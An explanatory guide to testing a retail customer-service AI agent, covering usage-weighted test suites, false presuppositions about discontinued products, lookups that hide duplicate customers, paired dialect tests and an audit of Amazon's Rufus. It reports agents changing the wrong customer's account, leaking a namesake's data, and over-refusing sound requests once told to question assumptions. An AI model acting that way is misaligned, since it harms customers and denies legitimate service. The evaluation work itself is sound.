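The shop will soon have more candidates than it can run, so it has to decide which request types should get the most test cases. The software engineer John Musa proposed basing this decision on an operational profile, a complete list of the operations that users perform with a system and the probability of each. *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Musa and Williams, 2014) describes how to build and use one. A team first identifies who or what starts operations, then lists the operations and has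 experts review the list. It takes the frequencies from logs or business data, or estimates them if it has neither, and divides each by the total to get the probabilities. The team then distributes its test cases in these proportions.

A simple example shows the benefit of dividing test time according to use. A system performs operation A 90% of the time and operation B 10% of the time. Each operation has ten faults, and the team has ten hours and needs an hour to find and fix one fault. If it spends five hours on each operation, five faults remain in each, and the total weighted by use is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. Spending nine hours on A and one on B reduces that total to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. But spending all ten hours on A reduces it further, to 0.1 × 10 = 1, so a team that weighted purely by use would never test the rare operation.

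Musa and Williams don't go that far. When they divide 500 test cases among the operations of a call-forwarding service by probability of use, the three rarest operations get none. They then require at least one case for each operation and give extra weight to critical ones. Recovery from a hardware failure has a probability of one in a million, but they multiply its share by 4,000, giving it 500 × 0.000001 × 4,000 = 2 cases. StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* also describes the approach as allocating effort by both use and criticality.

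The best argument for choosing tests by how often customers make each request is that testers can otherwise waste a lot of time on faults that customers never meet. Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many failures as removing 100 of these rare faults (0.2 a year compared with 0.02).

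This calculation counts every failure equally, whether it is a broken link to a return label or a refund sent to the wrong customer named Susan Clarke. To find serious failures before launch, the shop has to test requests that few customers make.

The disagreement is partly about what a test is for. *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes testing to find and remove defects from testing to measure how reliable the software already is. Zhao compares these to driving lessons and a driving test. An instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, so mistakes in a lesson are a poor measure of how well the learner usually drives. An examiner wants to see something like normal driving.

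### Why one suite needs reweighting to do both

Suppose the shop writes 200 cases, half ordinary and half off-path, and the agent passes 97% of the ordinary ones and 40% of the others, as in the earlier example. The suite gives testers 60 off-path failures to study. Its overall pass rate is 68.5%, far below what customers would experience, because only 5% of their requests are off-path. Weighting the two rates by their real shares gives the earlier figure of 94.2%. A suite of 200 cases in the real proportions would produce roughly this figure without weighting, but it would contain only ten off-path cases and about six off-path failures.

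Over-sampling difficult cases and correcting for it afterwards can work well. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo tried this with neural-network classifiers in *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021). Their program tended to select inputs that looked likely to cause errors, then adjusted its accuracy estimate to compensate. With the same number of tests, it found 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing sampling methods, and its accuracy estimates were about as precise. The researchers had a large pool of real inputs to draw from and knew the program's probability of selecting each one.

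The shop may not know its weights precisely. If off-path requests make up 10% of traffic instead of 5%, the estimate falls from 94.2% to 91.3%. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) leaves deriving a realistic profile from language-model usage data to future research. When a usage log is small, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses an uncertain profile instead of a single guess. The shop can do the same and report a range of 91% to 94%.

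The cases within each group must also be a fair sample of what customers send. The sixteen cases in the table are not, because the testers chose every combination on purpose and a quarter of the cases are about discontinued products. Reweighting could correct the share of discontinued products but would not make those four cases typical. To estimate everyday reliability, the shop should draw cases at random from its logs and report the results of the constructed cases separately, though the estimate will still leave out customers who gave up.

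### Ranking five request types

To find costly failures, the shop can rank request types by how often they occur, how much a failure costs (including harm to the customer), and how likely someone is to notice it in time to fix it. The third factor matters because staff and customers will catch visible errors after launch anyway. The figures below are invented and assume 10,000 conversations a month.

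| Request type | Requests per month | Cost of a failure | Chance of detection in time | Undetected cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a recalled heater | 2 | £2,000 | 10% | £3,600 |
| Return when two customers share a name | 10 | £120 | 20% | £960 |
| Return in dialect or indirect wording | 150 | £10 | 50% | £750 |
| Order for a discontinued product | 50 | £20 | 40% | £600 |
| Name spelt differently from the record | 40 | £5 | 90% | £20 |

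The last column is the number of requests multiplied by the cost and by the chance that nobody notices in time. The shop doesn't yet know the real failure rates, so the column shows the result if the agent fails every time. For the shared name, this gives 10 × £120 × 0.8 = £960.

If the requests were ranked only by frequency, unusual wording would come first and the recalled heater last. The heater moves to the top because an agent that explains how to switch it on could cause a fire, and the customer would have no reason to question the advice. The "Mueller" problem moves to the bottom because the agent tells the customer it can't find the order, and the customer then gives the order number or asks for a person.

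The ranking depends heavily on guesses. If the shop estimated the cost of a heater failure at £500 instead of £2,000, the undetected cost would be £900 and the shared name would come first. A manager and someone from customer service could fill in the table separately, then discuss the rows where they differ most. The shop can reasonably use the ranking to decide where to add cases, but it should keep at least one case for every request type, even the misspelt name.

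## Discontinued products and other false assumptions

The customer who wants her old dishwasher model again, here called the DW45, asks about delivery and assumes that the shop still sells it. Linguists call such an unstated claim a presupposition. The agent has to check whether the shop still sells the DW45, even though she didn't ask. If she had asked, the agent could simply have answered no.

### What "discontinued" can mean

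The factor table in the previous section has one level called "discontinued". Testers need to divide it further, because customers and some catalogues use "gone" or "no longer available" for several situations that require different answers.

| Situation | Record | Customer's message | Correct outcome | Forbidden outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by a successor | DW45 discontinued; successor DW50 on sale, 2 cm wider | "I'd like another DW45. When could it arrive?" | Explain that the DW45 is gone, offer the DW50, mention the width, and order only after a clear yes | A delivery date for the DW45, or a DW50 ordered without asking |
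| No longer sold, under warranty | Freezer discontinued; bought 14 months ago with a two-year warranty | "My freezer has stopped cooling. Can you fix it?" | Hand over to the repairs team with the order number and the fault | Refusing help because the freezer is discontinued |
| Out of stock | Red toaster on sale, none in stock, delivery due 14 May | "Why did you stop selling the red toaster?" | Explain that it is still on sale and give the date | Agreeing that the shop has stopped selling it |
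| Renamed | Kettle "Luna" now sold as "Nora", same item number | "How much is the Luna kettle?" | Give the price and explain the new name | Claiming that the shop doesn't sell it |
| Recalled | Heater discontinued; recall notice for fire risk | "How do I set the timer on my heater?" | Tell the customer to unplug it, and give the recall instructions | Explaining the timer |
| Never made | DW45 exists only in one width | "What did the slimline DW45 cost?" | Explain that there is no record of a slimline DW45 and ask what she needs | Inventing a price, or calling the slimline version discontinued |

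An agent that told all six customers "Sorry, that product is no longer available" would fail every case, and the customer who owns the heater might keep using it. The heater is both discontinued and recalled, so the policy also has to give the recall priority.

The kettle and the slimline dishwasher can look the same to the agent. If the catalogue doesn't store old names, a search for "Luna" returns nothing, just like a search for a product that never existed. In both cases, the fair outcome is for the agent to say it can't find the product and ask for a description or an item number. If the shop wants a better answer for the kettle, it has to add old names to the catalogue.

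A test should also check the reason the agent gives. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) altered answerable questions and their accompanying passages so that a model should often decline to answer, then scored whether it gave the right reason. One of their examples of a false premise is a question about a company's nonexistent "Mars division". The models used "missing information" as a catch-all reason, and it made up a quarter of all their predictions on questions with a single source document. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the same habit would be harmful in a shop. If a customer asks about a heater that is a fire risk and the agent replies, "I have no information about that heater", it has declined to answer but hasn't warned the customer of the danger.

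### Four routes to the same wrong reply

Suppose the agent writes, "Your DW45 can arrive on Thursday." Testers can't tell from the reply why the agent wrote this, but they usually can from the log of its tool calls.

The agent may have retrieved an old page. If the shop never took down its 2023 product page, a search can return it with a price and a delivery promise. The shop can fix this in its document collection by deleting or dating old pages and stating in the policy that only the catalogue determines what is on sale. The tester should leave the old page in the test copy of the records, because removing it would hide the problem.

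If the log contains no catalogue lookup, the model answered from memory, perhaps drawing on training text written when the DW45 was still on sale. That suggests a problem with the instructions or a missing check in the code. *CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 169 cases based on real shopping conversations, with a fixed set of product records and no web access. Most of the failures on required behaviour were product claims that the records didn't support, or unjustified assurances that a product would suit the customer. Three of the ten models still met more than 90% of the core requirements, so these errors aren't common in every model.

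A check in the code can block unsupported claims. In *RealWorldShop*, Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026) built a shopping agent with such checks. It succeeded in 82% of simulated shopping sessions, compared with 71% for the best existing system they tried. Their agent also kept better track of what the customer wanted, so the checks probably account for only part of the gain.

In a silent substitution, the search tool finds no DW45 for sale and returns the DW50 as the nearest match, and the agent arranges delivery without mentioning the change. If the result was not labeled as a near match, the search tool needs repair. If it was labeled, either the policy lacks a rule about substitutes or the model did not follow the rule.

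The log may also show that the agent retrieved the word "discontinued" and promised Thursday anyway. In that case the tools worked, but the model accepted the question's assumption despite the evidence. It is worth changing the model or rewording the instructions about false assumptions only in this case. A tester can confirm any of these diagnoses by pasting the correct catalogue record into the conversation and running it again. If the reply is then correct, the fault was in finding the record.

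### A rule for when an agent may act

Accepting a false assumption does more damage when the agent then changes a record. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for such cases. In its main example, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The request assumes that only one reservation matches, but the search returns one reservation and a count of two.

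Under the rule, the agent may act only if every claim behind the action meets one of these conditions:

- The agent has seen that the claim is true, for example because a search that lists every match returned one reservation.
- The agent has asked the user about the claim, and the user has settled it or has explicitly authorised the action anyway.
- The agent has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

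To state the first condition precisely, let σ be the set of all states of the records that could have produced what the agent has observed, and let φ be the set of states in which the claim is true. The claim is settled if it is true in every state in σ (σ ⊆ φ), refuted if it is true in none of them, and open otherwise. If the shop's catalogue lists the DW45 as discontinued, the claim that it is on sale is refuted. If the agent has found only an undated product page, the claim is open, because the page could exist whether or not the shop still sells the machine.

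The rule ignores how unlikely a problem is. If a lookup returns only the first matching customer, it never shows whether others match, so the agent would have to question every customer because a few share names. A shop may reasonably find this too strict, but it can avoid most of the questions by giving the agent a better lookup.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that neither a better model nor a stricter instruction can replace the better lookup. The agent chooses each step from what it has seen so far. If every lookup it may use gives the same results whether one record matches or two, it is equally likely to act before asking its first question in both cases. An instruction to be careful can make it ask more often, but the increase will be the same when only one record matches and nothing is wrong.

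### Lookups that list, count or hide a second record

To see what agents do in practice, Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 requests that each named a record, such as the reservation. Each agent had a search tool, a tool for opening records, and one action it could not undo. Its instructions stated only its role. Each agent ran every request five times under each type of search, and a run ended when the agent replied or asked a question. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent acted.

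| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents, average | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first match, with a limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| The first match, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
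| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The earlier agents used models from many developers, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The newest models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The agent should never have acted when two records matched. But if the search gave no sign of the second record, the result is better evidence about the tool than about the agent.

Most earlier agents could correctly report how many records matched when asked, but still acted on the visible record. Agents that opened the second record first acted in 8% of runs, compared with 74% for those that didn't. Agents chose whether to look, so some of that difference may be because more cautious agents were more likely to open the record. But when the researchers raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, it opened the second record in over 90% of runs instead of under 10%, and the share of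 runs in which it acted fell to under 5%.

The newest models opened the second record every time they saw a count. When they saw neither a count nor a note, they acted nearly as often as when only one record existed. A shop that upgrades its model can therefore expect a large improvement where its tools give some sign of a problem, and almost none elsewhere.

### When the customer makes the claim

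Customers also state their assumptions outright. In another set of 16 tasks, the user asked for an action and gave a reason that the records could contradict, for example "Cancel the order for Wei Zhang. It has not shipped." In half the runs, the order's record showed one shipment.

Stating the claim made the agents more careful. Among the 27 earlier agents that acted reliably when the claim was true, stating it lowered the share of runs with an action from 67% to 28% when the record showed a shipment or its equivalent, and raised that share from 83% to 95% when the record showed none. Whether the tool counted the shipment or listed it in full made almost no difference. The newest models never acted on a false claim.

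A claim about a different record had the opposite effect. When the user added, "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva", and the search returned one reservation and a count of two, the 18 earlier agents that were reliable with one record acted in 78% of runs, up from 65% without the sentence. GLM-4.7 was an extreme case: with the sentence, the share of runs in which it opened the second reservation fell from 79% to 5%, and the share in which it acted rose from 9% to 95%.

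Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier agents check a claim against the record they are about to change, but believe the user about any other record unless they can see it. The two sets of tasks differ in several other ways, so this is a guess. The appliance shop can try both kinds of claim. A customer might write "I haven't opened the box" about a kettle whose record includes a repair, or "I've only ever bought one dishwasher from you" when her account lists two.

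### Two customers with one name in τ-bench

The two customers named Susan Clarke pose the same kind of problem. In τ-bench, the simulated retailer's lookup by name and postcode returns only the first match. Nobody would notice this from the original tasks, because no two of the retailer's 500 customers share both a name and a postcode. Zhao and colleagues took the 87 retail tasks in which the customer has a postcode but no email address, and gave each customer a namesake on a different street in the same postcode area. They then tried several lookups with 13 earlier agents, in 1,131 conversations for each lookup and order of records. In the runs below, the simulated customer could give her street if the agent asked.

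| Lookup | Changes to the wrong account | Leaks of the namesake's data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No namesake | – | – | 66.0% |
| First match only, namesake stored first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| First match only, namesake stored second | 0% | 0% | 65.0% |
| All matches | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| All matches, with house numbers partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

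With the original lookup, the order of two rows in the database determined whether a stranger's account was at risk. In a smaller run of 40 tasks each, two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, still changed the wrong account in a combined 18 of 80 conversations, although both had always opened a second record when a count showed there was one.

Returning every match reduced the wrong changes but gave the agents the namesake's data, which they often repeated to the customer. Partly hiding the house numbers moved the leak into the agent's question. To let the customer choose, the agent read out both addresses, and it named the other customer's street in nearly two thirds of the conversations where that was possible. (The table counts this separately from leaks of full details.)

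With the street check, if several customers match, the tool returns an error requesting a street. It then returns an account only if the street matches. This design guarantees the zeros as long as the customer knows her street and tells the truth, so the more informative result is that agents completed as many tasks as they did without a namesake. Zhao and colleagues didn't test customers who lie or don't know the address, and they warn that anyone who knows the street gets through. The check would also fail for the two Susan Clarkes if mother and daughter live in the same house. The shop would then need another identifier, such as an order number.

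This happens less often in practice than in the experiment, where every customer shared a name with another. Lookups that return only the first match also seem to be rare. A survey of 418 lookup tools in the same study found four clear examples, three of them in benchmarks. A more common fault was a search that stopped after a fixed number of results without indicating that it had. Of the tools outside benchmarks that limited their results, about two in five gave no sign that more existed.

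### Varying the tools as well as the customer

A test suite that changes only the customer's words would miss nearly all of these differences. In the Sophia Silva task the request stayed the same, and the earlier agents' rate of acting ranged from 20% to 84% depending on what the search returned. A tester should therefore keep the DW45 message fixed and vary the catalogue's reply. The catalogue can return:

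- the full record, with its status and successor;
- the record without a status;
- the DW50, unlabelled, as the closest match;
- the first of two results, with a count;
- nothing.

The correct outcome depends on the tool's reply. If the tool returns the full record, the agent should offer the DW50. If the status is missing, the agent should look elsewhere or ask staff before promising anything. If the tool returns a count of two, the log also needs to record whether the agent opened the second result, because an agent that didn't open it may have answered correctly by luck.

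The shop should test the agent with the tool exactly as it will run after launch, and use the other versions to find out which faults the agent can handle. If the agent fails whenever the status is missing, making that field required is probably easier than finding a model that can manage without it.

### Reasoning doesn't replace looking

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but they can still miss false assumptions when they do. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) compared models with reasoning on and off, using questions built from about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims.

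They expressed each claim at five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with sources supporting it. At the strongest level, the reasoning models failed to challenge between 37% and 70% of the false claims. A shop can borrow the scale for the DW45, with a quote and an order in place of the article:

- "Do you sell the DW45?"
- "I think you still sell the DW45, don't you?"
- "Since you still sell the DW45, when could one arrive?"
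- "Please write me a quote for a new DW45."
- "Order me a DW45 today and send me the delivery date."

Reasoning also made the models less likely to stay neutral, so their errors sounded more confident. In a sample of 240 answers that supported false claims, 43% showed signs that the model had left out or misrepresented contrary evidence.

These results are weak evidence about the shop's agent, because the models dated from December 2025 or earlier and had no catalogue to check the claims against. The November study suggests that reasoning helps mainly when it leads the agent to look something up. More reasoning led gpt-oss-120b to open the second reservation. But in the altered τ-bench, where the lookup did not show the namesake, the same model changed the wrong account in 20, 19 and 17 of 87 conversations at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

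### Why the suite needs control cases

If a team responds to a few failures of this kind by telling the agent to question every assumption, the agent may get worse at ordinary requests. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compares several methods of catching false presuppositions. A typical method has the model list what a question presupposes, check each item and then answer. In almost every setting, methods that did better on questions with false presuppositions did worse on sound questions.

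The checking step was the main cause, because models tended to reject whatever they couldn't confirm. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 96% of the false presuppositions in questions about cancer, but accepted only 31% of the true ones. On simpler facts from a public database, it rejected 94% of the false presuppositions and accepted 76% of the true ones.

Even an agent that achieved the better pair of figures would serve the shop badly. Suppose that customers wrongly assume a product is still on sale in 50 of the shop's 10,000 monthly conversations, and rely on one true assumption in each of the other 9,950. The agent would catch 47 of the 50 errors but dispute about 2,360 sound requests. The real number of disputed requests should be much smaller, because a catalogue lookup should be far more reliable than comparing a claim with web pages. Still, a small error rate on common requests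 can outweigh success on rare ones.

Wang and colleagues also labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI models, and found false presuppositions in about 13. With sound and unsound questions weighted in that proportion, simply answering the question scored best on average. That average counts a needless correction and a missed false assumption equally, which is reasonable for trivia but not for a question about a recalled heater. The sample is also small and unrelated to shopping, so a shop should estimate the proportion among its own customers' questions.

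A test suite made up entirely of false assumptions can't detect whether an agent refuses questions it could answer. On the single-document questions in RefusalBench, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases in which it should have declined, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. Muhamed and colleagues were able to measure this because they included mildly altered cases that a competent model should resolve and answer.

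The November study contains an even clearer example. Zhao and colleagues had the lookup warn that other customers might match, and added a sentence to the retailer's policy telling the agent not to treat such a match as proof of identity. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then made no changes to wrong accounts, but they made none to the correct accounts either. When the researchers repeated the test without namesakes, completed tasks fell from 67 of 80 to 2 of 80.

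Each off-path test therefore needs a control case, a nearly identical ordinary request that the agent should complete. The control for the discontinued DW45 is an order for a dishwasher that the shop does sell. An agent passes the pair only if it refuses to promise the DW45 and sells the other dishwasher.

### A complete test: the cracked filter

The test below concerns a part for a discontinued dishwasher that is still under warranty. The test date is 1 June 2026. The policy allows the agent to sell parts, but only the repairs team can approve a free replacement.

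| Part of the test | Discontinued DW45 | Control: current DW50 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Ruth Bell; knows her email address but not her order number | The same |
| Order record | One DW45, delivered 10 September 2024, three-year warranty | One DW50, delivered 4 May 2026, three-year warranty |
| Catalogue | DW45 discontinued, successor DW50. Filter F45 fits only the DW45: £12, in stock. Filter F50 fits only the DW50: £14, in stock | The same |
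| Opening message | "The filter in my DW45 cracked when I rinsed it. Can I buy a new one?" | "I'd like a spare filter for my DW50. Can I buy one?" |
| Follow-up | "The DW50 filter looks the same. Just send me that if it's quicker." | "Yes, please order it", once the agent has given the price |
| Required outcomes | Look up the order and both filters. Tell Ruth that the warranty runs until September 2027 and that the repairs team may replace the filter free. Explain that the F50 doesn't fit. Hand over with the order number, part number and fault | Find the F50, state the price, and order one after her yes |
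| Forbidden outcomes | Refusing help because the DW45 is discontinued; ordering either filter; promising a free filter before staff approve it; refunding the dishwasher | Refusing; handing over; ordering the F45; questioning whether the shop still sells the DW50 |

In her opening message, Ruth assumes that she has to pay. An agent that sells her an F45 for £12 has found the right part and answered her question, but has cost her money that the warranty might have saved. Only the dishwasher is discontinued, not the filter, so an agent that reads only the first record may send her away.

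The follow-up adds a claim that the catalogue contradicts and tests whether the agent still remembers the warranty after the subject has changed. Yang and colleagues found that general-purpose models averaged 1.08 out of 2 for single replies but 0.80 for handling a whole session, so a test that ends after the first reply would probably be too easy.

In the control, Ruth asks for a spare and nothing is broken, because the correct outcome has to be a sale. If she reported a cracked DW50 filter instead, the agent should hand that request over too, and an agent that handed over every request would pass both tests. A second control helps find the cause of a failure. The tester changes only the DW45's status, to "on sale", and keeps the required outcomes the same. If the agent repeatedly passes this version but fails the original, the word "discontinued" is causing the failure.

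The tester can then change what the tools return while keeping Ruth's messages the same. If the search for a DW45 filter returns only the F50, the agent should check which machine the F50 fits, and either find the F45 through the dishwasher's record or tell the repairs team that it couldn't find the part. If the order record has no warranty date, the agent should hand the question over without telling Ruth that she is covered.

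## Dialects, accents and indirect wording

Ruth's messages in the filter test are in standard English, which is what testers tend to write. Another customer with the same dishwasher and warranty might describe the problem differently. To test whether the agent serves both equally well, the shop has to keep the facts fixed and change only the wording.

### What counts as a dialect

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) defines a dialect as a variety of a language with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation, which speakers of other varieties can still understand. It adds that whether people call a variety a language depends on politics and social standing rather than structure. Standard English is also a dialect by this definition, the one that people expect in schools and offices. An accent is the pronunciation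 alone. If a customer from Glasgow uses standard grammar and vocabulary, her accent could cause trouble for a telephone agent but not for a text chat agent.

Dialects follow grammatical rules. For example, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, show that "She is always studying" can become "She always studying" or "She always be studying" in African American English. A customer who writes "This kettle too big" in that dialect hasn't made a mistake, because its grammar regularly leaves out "is" in such sentences. An error breaks the rules of the writer's own dialect, and a typo such as "ketlte" is a typing mistake. Slang is informal vocabulary, which speakers of any dialect may use.

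If test messages differ in more than dialect, testers can't tell whether dialect caused a failure. Harvey and colleagues examined a dataset that earlier researchers had used to look for dialect bias. It pairs tweets in African American English with standard versions written by crowdworkers. The instructions told the workers to remove emoticons and spell out acronyms, but some also removed swear words without being asked. In over 10% of the pairs, the original contained more swear words than the standard version. If a model responds worse to the originals, it may be reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect.

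Vocabulary can change what a customer receives. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who asks an agent to buy "red pants". A British shopper wants underwear, but an agent that assumes American English will order trousers. The appliance shop's customers may ask for a "hoover" when the catalogue lists only vacuum cleaners. The language model will almost certainly recognise the word, but the search tool may not match it to those products.

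### Building a pair

A paired test puts the same request in two wordings and compares the outcomes. The tester first sets the facts and the correct outcome, for example those of the ordinary kettle return. The tester then keeps the model, policy and tools the same and restores the records before every run.

Next, the tester writes a standard message and rewords it.

| Wording | Opening message | Same request? |
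|---|---|---|
| Standard | "The kettle from my last order is too big. Can I return it?" | – |
| Missing "to be" | "The kettle from my last order too big. Can I return it?" | Yes |
| Formal | "I am writing about the kettle from my last order. As it is too big, I would be grateful if you could arrange its return." | Yes |
| Indirect | "I was hoping to send back the kettle from my last order, because it's too big." | Yes |
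| Vague | "The kettle from my last order is bigger than I expected." | No, she may want to keep it |

Someone then has to check that the new version means the same thing as the standard message. A good checker speaks the dialect and hasn't seen the standard message. She reads the new version and writes down what the customer wants, and the tester compares her note with the original request. Names, dates and order numbers must match exactly.

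The vague message fails this check. It is still a useful test case, but here the correct outcome is for the agent to ask whether the customer wants to return the kettle. If the tester paired it with the standard message, the agent could lose marks for a question that any good shop assistant would ask.

Finally, the tester runs both versions to the end of the conversation. The customer's later messages need the same style of wording as the first, or the test of that style covers only the agent's first reply. The tester records success or failure for each version and keeps the two results together.

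### McNemar's exact test

Suppose the shop runs 100 pairs, each with a standard and a dialect version.

| | Dialect version succeeds | Dialect version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version succeeds | 80 | 12 |
| Standard version fails | 3 | 5 |

The agent succeeds with 92 standard requests and 83 dialect requests, a gap of 9 points. A language model can give different results on two runs of the same message, so part of the gap may be luck.

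McNemar's exact test estimates how easily luck could produce such a gap. The 85 pairs in which both versions had the same result don't show which wording works better, so the test ignores them. If wording made no difference, each of the other 15 pairs would be equally likely to favour either version, like the toss of a coin. The test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3:

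p = 2 × [C(15,0) + C(15,1) + C(15,2) + C(15,3)] / 2¹⁵ = 2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 32,768 = 0.035

C(15,3) is the number of ways to choose 3 pairs out of 15, and the factor of 2 accounts for chance favouring either wording. If the wording had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so the shop has found a difference by that standard.

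The strength of the evidence for the same 9-point gap depends on how the disagreeing pairs split. If 20 requests succeeded only in standard English and 11 only in dialect, p would be 0.15. If 9 succeeded only in standard English and none only in dialect, p would be 0.004. When only five pairs disagree, p can't fall below 0.0625, even if all five favour standard English. A small test that finds no significant gap therefore doesn't show that the agent serves both groups equally.

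The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Ten rewordings of one kettle return are likely to fail together, so the shop shouldn't count them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

Counting dialect failures only among requests that succeed in standard English can overstate the effect of dialect, because it ignores requests that succeed only in dialect. In the example, this measure gives 12 out of 92, or 13%, and leaves out the three pairs that went the other way. Pan and colleagues report both this measure and the change in overall accuracy for multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o-mini failed 11.2% of the exam questions in Singaporean English that it had answered correctly in standard English, but its overall accuracy fell by only 2.8 points, from 71.5%. For every hundred questions, the switch to Singaporean English turned about eight right answers wrong and about five wrong answers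 right. Pan and colleagues prefer the 11.2% figure because it covers questions that the model is known to be able to answer. However, a harmless rewording would also produce some losses by that measure, because models are inconsistent.

### The audit of Amazon's Rufus

Harvey and colleagues made this kind of comparison with Rufus, the assistant in Amazon's shopping app, which answered questions about products and orders. They took 30 questions that Amazon had published as examples and wrote each one in standard English and five dialects: African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They then made each version less tidy in three steps, first removing capitals, then removing punctuation, and finally adding typos. This gave 30 × 6 × 4 = 720 prompts, which they entered by hand. They asked each one only once because Rufus gave the same answer when they repeated a prompt.

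The researchers marked a response as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or claimed it couldn't find something, and as incorrect if it was wrong or didn't address the question. Compared with responses to standard English, responses to Indian and Singaporean English were unsure significantly more often, and responses to Indian, Singaporean and African American English were incorrect significantly more often. They reported no significant increase for Appalachian or Chicano English, but many of the Chicano prompts were identical to the standard ones because the software that produced them found nothing to change.

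Many of Rufus's errors came from questions that left out a form of "to be". When a question about a particular product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases. Without the verb, as in "This jacket machine washable?", it answered incorrectly in 25 of 36 cases, searching for other products instead of answering about the one on the page.

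A rise from 6% to 69% is too large to put down to chance, but the 144 prompts are 24 versions each of only six questions, so the evidence is narrower than that number suggests. Some prompts also contained other dialect features, such as "this here" in "this here jacket machine washable?", so the missing verb wasn't the only change. The appliance shop could check whether the missing verb alone affects its own agent by removing "is" from fifty product questions and changing nothing else.

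Pan and colleagues isolated single rules in this way on much larger sets of questions. They tested three models, Gemma-2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini, which are small and now old. Three rules were especially harmful: leaving out "to be", using "y'all" for "you", and using "it" where standard English has "there", as in "It's a problem with my order". On questions where one of these rules applied, it alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss from the full dialect. A shop with little time could therefore start with a few common constructions and add whole dialects later.

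Amazon lists more than 50 upgrades to the assistant since its launch in 2024. The assistant now chooses between several language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Amazon's Nova. It also helps with returns and cancellations and can connect a customer to an employee. Amazon renamed it Alexa for Shopping on 13 May 2026, though according to MediaPost's *Amazon Shifts Strategy, Replaces Rufus With Alexa Shopping Agent*, Rufus technology still runs parts of it.

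Amazon's account of the upgrades doesn't mention dialects, so it's unclear whether the old fault remains. Two of the changes make this worth checking. Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reports that customers can now get AI answers from the main search bar. The search bar's software presumably has to decide whether the customer has typed a question or a search, and Rufus got that decision wrong when the verb was missing. In November, CNA's *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa* reported that a small group of invited American customers could also shop by text message, where people often write informally.

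### Fourteen wordings on three benchmarks

Rufus mostly answered questions, but *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether wording also affects what agents do. It used three existing benchmarks for email and office assistants. For each of 400 questions in EnronQA, a search tool fetches five emails from a person's archive and the model answers from them. ToolTalk has 50 conversations in which an agent calls tools, and a conversation succeeds only if the agent makes every required call and takes no incorrect action. WorkBench has 90 email tasks, which a program scores by checking the final state of the records, much as in τ-bench.

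Each request had 14 reworded versions. A language model wrote ten of them, in five pairs of styles: direct and indirect, formal and casual, concise and verbose, calm and emotional, grammatical and ungrammatical. A rule-based program produced the other four, in Indian, Singaporean, Black South African and Nigerian English. The direct, concise, calm and grammatical versions served as controls, because a plain rewrite shouldn't change much.

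Each version had to pass several checks before it entered the test. A program confirmed that it kept every number and every protected detail, such as an email address. A second language model judged whether it made exactly the same request as the original and had the intended style. For dialects, the style check required at least two documented features of that dialect. For most of the marked styles, the model also judged whether a person might have typed the message. Two of the researchers then independently labelled 120 versions, and they agreed on meaning every time and on style and naturalness in about 80% of cases. Those 120 covered six styles but none of the dialects, so the dialect versions had weaker checks.

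The table shows the results for their main model, gpt-5.6-terra. Changes are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks p below 0.05.

| Wording | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (success rate) | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Verbose | −3.0* | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Emotional | +0.5 | −8.7 | −8.5* |
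| Ungrammatical | −1.8 | −9.3* | −4.1 |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Singaporean English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
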